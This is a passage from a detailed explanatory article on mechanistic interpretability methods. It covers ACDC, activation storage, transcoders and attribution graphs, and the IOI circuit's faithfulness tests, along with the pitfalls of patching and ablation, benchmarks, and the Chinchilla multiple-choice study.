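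2. Starting at the output, the program takes one incoming link and replaces what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then runs the model on the clean prompt.
3. The program compares the resulting probabilities with the full model's. If removing the link has widened the gap by less than the threshold, the link stays out. Otherwise the program restores it.
4. Once it has tested every link into the output, the program moves back to the next component and repeats the test, with all the earlier removals still in place. It can skip components that no longer connect to the output.
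5. When the program reaches the input, the remaining links are the proposed circuit.

ACDC still needs about one run per link, so it saves the researcher's attention rather than computation. Scoring the links with attribution patching also saves much of the computation.

The result also depends on the threshold and on the order of the tests. Suppose two heads carry the same information and either one is enough. Removing the first does almost no damage, so the program leaves it out. Removing the second then does a lot of damage, so the program keeps it. The finished circuit contains only the second head, but testing them in the opposite order would have kept the first instead.

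More importantly, ACDC automates localisation only. It leaves the explanation to a person, and that is where Google DeepMind's researchers spent months on Chinchilla.

### Preparing the prompts

The program also can't choose the prompts. Patching at individual positions requires the clean and corrupted prompts to line up token by token, so a name that splits into two tokens can misalign a pair. The model must also be able to do the task. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before their addition problems because a small research model did much better with it.

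When a task has exact rules, a short script can do most of this work. The same team studied addition using all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Behaviours such as making up facts have no complete set of inputs to list, so someone has to think of a useful contrast. The team compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, recognises familiar names.

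Researchers rarely report how long prompt design takes. It can stop a project for a while. In his Othello log, Nanda describes looking for a principled pair of games and giving up, but he doesn't time the search separately. Prompt design could easily be one of the larger hidden demands on researchers' time, especially outside algorithmic tasks, but there isn't enough evidence to rank it.

### Getting activations out of a large model

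To use any of these methods, a researcher must be able to read and change a model's activations. A free library makes this easy for GPT-2 small, but doing it for large models can require a separate software project.

In a 2024 progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind called good tooling essential and described some of the obstacles. The team works in JAX, a Google library that compiles a model's code into a fast program before running it. Changing the prompt length, the number of prompts or which activations to save can trigger another compilation. Researchers change these things constantly while exploring, so they notice the delays more often than an engineer who serves the same model all day.

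Speeding up compilation made memory problems worse. JAX can compile a model's layers quickly as a loop because they are nearly identical. But the team's usual way of saving activations from a loop stored them for every layer, even when the researcher wanted only one. This could use up the memory, so some experiments that worked with the slow-compiling version became impossible on the same hardware. In preliminary tests, the team's fix made compilation several times faster for a model with 12 billion parameters. The team also had to insert its tools into model code that other people maintained and kept changing. The update doesn't give the hours spent on any of this, but it shows why a simple experiment may need weeks of preparation by someone who is mainly a programmer.

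Anthropic ran into a problem of scale in the same year, when it moved from training sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model to training them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It described the size of such models as an engineering challenge that required heavy parallel computation. According to Strad, a recent graduate who summarised a recorded discussion among Anthropic's researchers, the team shuffled the training activations from many texts so that their order would not affect what the autoencoder learned. As the data grew towards petabytes (thousands of terabytes), shuffling delayed experiments more and more, until the team decided it was worth designing a new method. Strad's account is second-hand and gives no figure for the delay.

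It isn't clear that every team needs to shuffle. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. But in a joint report on 2025 replications by five research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that leaving it out made training less stable and had little effect on the final result. The replications used much smaller models, and the report suggests that large batches may make shuffling less important. A small team should probably try training without a full shuffle before building a system to do one.

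Storage is a problem even for small models. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, saving every layer's activations for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, by the joint report's estimate. Most researchers instead keep a small buffer of activations and refill it as training uses it up.

By May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire had described saving activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model about a thousand times larger than the small Llama model. In its post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the company wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer, which take up about 33 terabytes after compression. That is about 11 kilobytes per token, compared with 130 for the Llama model, because the Llama estimate covers every layer. Saving every layer of a small model can therefore take more storage per token than saving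 one layer of a model a thousand times larger.

At 100 tokens per second, the Kimi job would have taken 347 days. Goodfire modified an inference server, which is software for answering many users' requests quickly, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines finished the job in six hours, while a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. Inference servers gain speed by combining unrelated texts and splitting long ones, so the engineers also had to write code to match each activation to its token. The six hours don't include the time spent building the system, which the post doesn't give.

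### Training a replacement model

To build an attribution graph after saving activations, the researcher still has to train the sparse approximation that replaces the MLP layers in the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

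The authors estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, or roughly 26 hours on a machine with eight. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours on one chip, or roughly 20 days on eight. The larger run would take 18 times as long partly because the authors also assume three times as much training text.

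These estimates are for one successful run. A team new to the method can expect to need several runs because, according to the joint report, the training settings affect one another and a bad combination can leave many features that never activate.

Training a separate transcoder for each layer takes less computing than training a cross-layer transcoder, but the resulting graphs take longer to read. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all meant "Copenhagen", which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. This saves a person from labelling near-duplicates. But the original model may have built up the signal over several layers, in which case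 the simpler graph would hide this.

### Reading the graph by hand

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Software removes those with little influence on the output, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Pruning more makes the graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from parts of the computation the graph leaves unexplained.

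A person then has to label the features. As with SAE latents, they look at the texts on which each feature is active, but they also look at the words it promotes and the features it connects to. Features near the input or output are often easy to label because many respond to a particular word or make the model produce one. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take longer. The team sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

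Next, the researcher groups features that play the same role. In the acronym prompt, three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method did everything it needed. The team calls the manual step labour-intensive and says it probably loses information.

Finally, the researcher tests the proposed explanation on the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a group of features for Texas. When the team suppressed that group and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

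Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that understanding the circuits they saw took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Most attempts also failed to produce a good explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper that applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

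If each attempt took three hours and a quarter succeeded, each success would take 12 hours of reading on average. The true figure could be lower, since researchers may give up quickly on a hopeless graph, or higher, because neither paper says whether the few hours include designing the prompt and running the follow-up tests. The researchers acknowledge that the quarter is hard to quantify, and they decided themselves what counted as satisfying. They add that even their successful cases explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

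Some failures come from what the method leaves out. The March 2025 version takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model found it by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention. This should help explain some of these cases, but it also gives researchers more to read.

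Other graphs fail because the replacement model is inaccurate. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. These nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce, so nobody could trace the model's refusal back through them.

### Ready-made tools and the work they leave

A newcomer can now skip most of the preparation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for generating graphs on open models and a website, Neuronpedia, where people can generate them without their own hardware. Other groups have released trained transcoders, so researchers who study a supported model avoid the 210 hours of training and the storage requirements. By the time of the joint report, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site, though it is unknown how many of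 them anyone understood.

The five groups reproduced many of the original findings. For example, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model also used Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. This is fairly good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, although Anthropic researchers co-wrote the report. The graphs still had uninterpretable and missing parts, and in many cases error nodes obscured the important circuits. The report gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether the original success rate of a quarter was typical.

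Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows that even an easy task can leave many features to read. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this. Goodfire took the 16 most influential features for each of the model's ten most likely next tokens, a total of 160 before removing duplicates, and did not group them by hand.

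The team then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years to find out what those features did. One feature's effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year, although it looked like a general "greater than" feature because it was most active on texts just before a larger number. It could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. The team could not have learned either fact from a graph of one prompt. They also picked the examples in the write-up by hand for being clear or interesting, so the remaining features were probably harder to explain.

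Anthropic's team made a similar mistake with addition. Based on sample texts, it labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but the feature detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. The researchers could correct the label because they could plot the feature's response to all 10,000 addition problems. They ask how much worse their labels must be for features about refusing requests, where no such plot exists.

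Language models may take over more of the labelling. In the 2024 update, Google DeepMind's Gemini explained a feature that the team had thought uninterpretable, though the team says it had tried for only 30 seconds. The joint report lists having AI agents interpret graphs and test explanations as an open problem. It also proposes timing how long researchers take, with different tools, to go from noticing a new behaviour to confirming a correct explanation of it. Those times would be far more useful than GPU hours for deciding which tools speed up the research.

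## Why do patching and ablation experiments mislead researchers?

Patching and ablation can give misleading results even when the code is correct. A researcher who removes a component has to put something in its place, and the result depends on the replacement. The rest of the model may also respond to the change in ways it never would on ordinary text. Both problems arose in the 2022 work on the IOI circuit. Because other researchers have tested that circuit so often, it is the best case for seeing how large the errors can be.

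### How the IOI circuit is supposed to work

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps. It finds the names in the sentence, rules out any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the remaining name.

The team worked backwards from the output, using a version of activation patching called path patching. Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives from a head, while path patching changes it only along chosen routes, such as the route straight to the logits. The team found three heads with a large positive effect along that route and called them Name Mover Heads. At the last position, these heads mostly attend to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy the name to the output.

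The team next asked why the Name Movers attend to Mary rather than John. Using path patching, they found four earlier heads that reduce the Name Movers' attention to John, which they called S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, here John). These four heads pass on which name occurred twice and where it first occurred. When the team altered the two signals separately, changing the position had the larger effect.

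Even earlier heads detect the repetition. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction Heads also detect it, but they rely on Previous Token Heads. A Previous Token Head marks the word after the first "John" as following "John", and an Induction Head then attends from the second "John" to that marked word.

These five classes are enough to carry out the algorithm, but the team found two more, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the model less likely to predict the right name, perhaps because this limits the loss from confident mistakes. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when the usual heads are removed.

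The circuit doesn't explain what the MLP layers do. The model still did the task well when the team removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first together.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's, with every head outside the circuit ablated. For faithfulness, the team measured the gap between them:

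|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

This is 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still leave out half the mechanism. If a model runs two identical circuits that can each produce the right answer, a researcher who finds only one of them will still measure perfect faithfulness.

The completeness test is meant to catch this. The researcher removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and compares what is left:

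incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example, K could be the whole circuit the researcher found. Removing it leaves nothing of the researcher's account, but the full model still uses the other circuit, so the gap is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could only try some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. The sets found by the greedy search usually mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't explain them.

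Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least some circumstances. For each head, the team removed a chosen set of other heads, then measured the effect of removing that head too. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a fairly weak test, because the team could choose whichever other heads brought out each head's effect.

The team compared the published circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit's gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the published one. A team that judged circuits only by faithfulness would have chosen it. But it did worse when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. So there is good evidence that the 26 heads in the published circuit matter,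 but not that the list is complete.

### Choosing what to average over

In early versions of the project, the team replaced each ablated head's output with its average over IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still contained information that a name had been repeated, even though an average over many different names shouldn't identify any one of them.

Suppose an attention head writes 1 along one direction whenever a name is repeated. Along another direction, it writes +1 if the repeated name came first and −1 if it came second. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. Over a balanced set of indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, which all repeat a name, the second value averages to 0 but the first is still 1, so every later head still receives the repetition signal after the ablation.

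At first, ablating the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads appeared to have little effect. Taken at face value, this meant that the heads that detect the repeated name were unimportant.

The team solved this by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so the first number in the example also averages to 0. They also averaged over each template separately, since the fifth word might be a name in one template and a verb in another.

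This solution won't carry over directly to other tasks. A researcher has to decide what information an ablation should remove, then check that this information varies across the reference sentences. If the reference sentences are too much like the task, important heads will look dispensable. If they are too different, the ablation may also damage unrelated abilities.

### A stricter test of the same circuit

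The IOI researchers later said that causal scrubbing, a method developed at Redwood Research, was a more robust way to validate a circuit. The researcher first writes down which information each component should use and pass on. A program then replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a head outputs only the position where the repeated name first occurred, its output on any other sentence where that position is the same should work just as well. The program makes all the replacements at once, treating each route through the model separately, and the researcher measures how much of the behaviour remains.

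One of the IOI authors applied causal scrubbing to the published circuit and reported the results in a comment on the team's retrospective. In the loose version, which let information pass through any MLP layer along the circuit's paths, the scrubbed model had an average logit difference of 1.85, about 50% of the original. In the strict version, which kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, the average fell to 0.83, or 22%. The standard deviations were 57 and 64 percentage points, so the results varied widely from sentence to sentence.

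These figures are much lower than 87% mainly because they come from a test of a stronger claim. In the paper's faithfulness test, any head in the circuit could influence any later one. For example, a Duplicate Token Head could affect a Name Mover directly, although in the team's explanation it acts through the S-Inhibition Heads. Causal scrubbing blocks paths that aren't part of the explanation. It also uses activations from individual sentences rather than averages, which probably adds noise, and the comment doesn't measure the two effects separately.

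These results suggest that the 26 heads are enough for most of the behaviour when the MLP layers are running, but that the proposed connections between the heads explain at most half of it. The drop from 50% to 22% also suggests that the MLP layers contribute more to the behaviour than the circuit diagram implies.

Few projects use route-by-route ablation, partly because it takes so much compute. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) left it out of its experiments because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

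### Self-repair hides important components

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. When a researcher ablates it, later heads add 1.4 more than usual, so the logit difference falls by only 0.6. The researcher may conclude that the head is minor, even though it contributed more than three times as much as the ablation suggests.

Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case when they ablated all three Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any copying heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect, which they called Backup Name Movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved much like Name Movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

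Patching a whole component can produce a false negative because backup components that are normally dormant become active, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Tom McGrath and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 under the name "Hydra effect".

The IOI team suspected that dropout during training causes self-repair, in which a model compensates for missing parts, and Nanda suspected the same of Othello-GPT. But McGrath's group also found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause, and researchers can't avoid the problem just by choosing a model trained without it.

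Comparing ablation with direct logit attribution helps. In the invented example, attribution would give the head 2.0 and ablation would give it 0.6, and a gap that large is a reason to look for backups. Researchers can also ablate a whole group of similar heads and then search the ablated model again, as the IOI team did. But backups found this way may do little in the intact model, so they may not belong in an explanation of its normal behaviour.

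### One circuit can have many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues took the published IOI circuit and changed only how they measured it. They had good reason to worry about measurement, because no two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same method.

Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Replacing activations with values from a single three-name sentence, rather than an average over many, lowered the scores, as did ablating heads at every token position instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

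A more detailed test of a circuit doesn't always give a lower score. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which matches the description better, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Causal scrubbing, which is also meant to test the connections, gave 50% or less.

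Even the order of the arithmetic makes a difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio:

score = average F(C) / average F(M)

The alternative is to calculate a ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%, while averaging the ratios gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. The ratio can be enormous for sentences where the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

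Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that scores 87% on average may therefore match the model poorly on many individual sentences, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out in the average.

A toy model shows why no single score is the correct one. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm is known because a program wrote its weights. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, which suggests the connection isn't part of the circuit, but setting the value to zero (zero ablation) destroys the position information, which suggests it is. An earlier comparison used zero ablation to define the true circuit but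 searched for it by swapping in values from other inputs, and its three search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The test should match the claim. If a circuit is described as a set of connections, the test needs to ablate connections. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation if they want to take that step as given. Because the right method depends on the claim, a score of 87% in one paper and 95% in another aren't comparable unless the methods match.

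### Patching one direction can create an effect

Information in a model often lies along a direction in its activations rather than in a whole head or layer. Researchers therefore sometimes patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch is:

patched activation = original + (source value along v − original value along v) × v

Researchers often choose the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v so that the patch changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that the trained direction can look like a discovery even when the model doesn't normally use it.

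A toy network takes a number x and stores it in three hidden units as (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

A researcher now runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The original units are (1, 0, 1) and the source units are (5, 0, 5). The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits that difference equally between the first and second units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had patched the third unit, even though the patch left that unit unchanged. The patch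 instead uses the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

This can happen in a real MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output.

The team used DAS to look for the signal that determines which position the Name Movers avoid. They searched the layer 8 MLP neurons, which earlier work suggested played little part in the task, and the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A 100% reduction means the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger reduction means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

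| What the team patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP layer, the patch lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. As a control, the team replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction with an even stronger effect. The success of such a patch is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

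Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the genuine carrier. Patching that unit from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5. But the third unit's direction also has a disconnected part, because some mixtures of the second and third units cancel out at the output. Without that part, the patch gives only 1.8, so the test can reject a correct answer.

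They also thought the real example was weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as finding nothing. A percentage reduction in the logit difference can sound impressive when nothing important has happened. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved, but the model still gives the same answer.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. That is a fair defence of the metric, but Wu and colleagues are right that the disconnected-part test isn't decisive by itself. The random-weights control is harder to dismiss. The two groups agree on a good deal, since both found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and very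 little of it in the MLP neurons.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. The paper proves that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If the approximation holds for the MLP example, the rest of the layer's activation has an effect of about −8 − 46.7 = −54.7 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to the residual stream, where the direction that both groups accept exceeds the whole by 17 points. Exceeding the whole is neither proof of an illusion nor evidence of a cleaner discovery.

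Much of the excess comes from the training objective. The usual form of DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to find directions that leave out the parts of the state that counteract them. On the CausalGym benchmark, it scored a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction at the last state before the output to match the effect of changing the whole input. This brought its effect close to that target across fourteen models.

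The easiest precaution is to report the whole-activation patch alongside every learned patch, since it needs no training. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where information at that position cannot bypass the patch, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

### The circuit can change with the sample of prompts

All of these tests start from a circuit that someone has already found, but a different sample of prompts might have led to a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation for automated circuit discovery based on attribution patching. The experiments covered three tasks, including IOI, and three models: GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters.

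For each combination, they drew 100 new datasets by picking prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole search on each. They then compared the circuits in pairs, dividing the number of connections found in both circuits by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72.

Part of the variation comes from the model. On GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each connection varied across individual prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the average. Gradient-based estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the average. If a search keeps only the connections above some threshold, small changes in these averages can produce a different circuit.

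The settings sometimes mattered even more. On one of the Llama models, changing how the search combined scores across prompts and which replacement values it used produced a circuit whose overlap with a typical one was only 0.086.

These results don't show that the hand-built IOI circuit is equally unstable. Many of the automatic circuits were poor, and the resampled ones disagreed with their model's answer on 44% of prompts on average. Some of the Llama circuits for IOI had as few as three connections, so one change could alter the overlap a lot. The measure also treats every connection as equally important, so the most important connections may be stable even if the others change. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, with newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts.

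Still, a researcher who runs the search once would see none of this variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest running it on at least 100 resampled datasets, reporting the average overlap, and calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. Resampling is practical with attribution patching, but much less so for a circuit that took people months to work out. In that case, a team could at least repeat its main measurements on several samples.

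### What the benchmarks have settled

Benchmarks let researchers compare methods fairly, but they haven't shown that the best-scoring circuit is the right explanation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and a fixed counterfactual version of every prompt, so that everyone ablates in the same way. Some of the test data is private, including IOI prompts with names and objects that researchers haven't seen.

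MIB also uses a different formula for faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.0 for the circuit and 2.0 for the fully ablated model. The older ratio gives the circuit 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%, although the fully ablated model would score 50%. The MIB formula subtracts the fully ablated model's logit difference from both terms, so the circuit scores (3.0 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 50%.

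MIB measures the faithfulness of circuits at many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, instead of judging a single circuit. One of its two scores is higher for circuits that perform the task more strongly. The other measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, with 0 as the best result. Earlier papers had often confused these two aims. Of the methods Mueller and colleagues compared, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits. DAS was best at locating particular variables, while SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons.

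A competition later that year gave more evidence that ablation choices matter. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that attribution patching with counterfactual values came within 0.03 of GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI. The gap was 0.29 when the same method used average values, and 0.75 for a random circuit. But the competition tested every circuit with counterfactual values, which favours methods that also use them to find circuits. A better faithfulness score also didn't mean a more accurate circuit, since on a separate model with a known circuit built in, average values were slightly better at identifying the true connections (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

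The competition also tested some remedies. One team used resampling to discard connections whose effect kept changing sign, and made two other changes to how it selected connections. It scored 0.02 on the same IOI test, a small improvement, but on multiple-choice questions with a Llama model it scored 0.45, much worse than an existing method's 0.13. Another team did well by combining the scores of several search methods. Only three teams entered this part, so it is too early to treat either approach as standard.

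Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits gets the better faithfulness score. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, and counted as better the one that more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

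The published IOI circuit matched the full model's answer 99% of the time on the new prompts. This is compatible with the original 87%, since a circuit can lose some of the logit difference and still give the right name the higher logit. But when Geng and colleagues compared the circuit with altered versions of itself, a score based on mean ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 33.9% of pairs, while a score based on values from other prompts did so in 4.4%.

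That comparison is somewhat biased toward the second method, because Geng and colleagues also used values from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. They have more direct evidence that the altered surroundings cause the wrong rankings. When they restored some of the signals that the circuits would have received in the intact model, the ranking reversed in 96 of 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked wrongly. They chose both the pairs and the signals, so this doesn't show how often the remedy would work elsewhere. A researcher who doesn't yet know which circuit is better also can't choose the signals in the same way.

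## Why do projects stall after finding the parts that matter?

Researchers can be unable to say what a circuit's parts compute even when the circuit passes every ablation test. In three well-documented projects, two at Google DeepMind and one on a training programme for new researchers, the teams found parts that mattered but struggled to explain them, probably for different reasons.

### Lettered answers in Chinchilla

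In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They used multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, and studied how the model gets from knowing the right answer to choosing its letter. They did not study how it knows the answer. Choosing the letter is itself difficult for a language model. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose correctly 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the large version did so 68% of the time.

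The standard tools worked. Direct logit attribution identified 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. When the team patched in the activations of all 45 from a prompt with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that prompt's answer. Attention patterns showed what some of the heads did. The most interesting, which the team called Correct Letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output.

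The team next asked how these heads recognise the right letter, which they do by matching a query at the end of the prompt to the key at that letter. Three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to do the task as well as the full vectors. In those three dimensions, the keys for the four letters sat at the corners of a tetrahedron.

The team guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that a query for "second item" matches the key for "second item". It tested this on altered prompts. Using semicolons or full stops instead of line breaks between the answers made no significant difference, which fits the guess. If the guess were right, replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters should have made no difference either, but the three dimensions then recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the heads contributed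 almost nothing, though this is a weaker test because Chinchilla did the task badly with numbers anyway.

Lieberum and colleagues described the heads' algorithm in a few lines of pseudocode but warned that its variable names were correct only "to a first approximation". When the list was labelled with random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter. Code has no natural way to express "the second item, but less so". The pseudocode alone isn't enough to predict what the heads would do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

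Nanda, a co-author but not one of the main contributors, called the work "a many month manual slog" and the infrastructure a massive pain. He didn't say how much of the time went to infrastructure. He guessed that features are this messy in models of every size, which would make small models the better place to study them.

A reply under his post gives a possible explanation, which is that the model can use "third item", "labelled C" and "comes after two wrong answers" all at once, and nothing pushes it to rely on only one. In ordinary text the second option is nearly always B, so training does little to separate "second" from "labelled B". If that is right, the researchers were trying to give a single name to several features, and "Nth item in the list" is just one of them.

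### Fifty thousand neurons and 1,500 athletes

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts from the same laboratory, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues deliberately chose a task that they expected to be spread across many neurons. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

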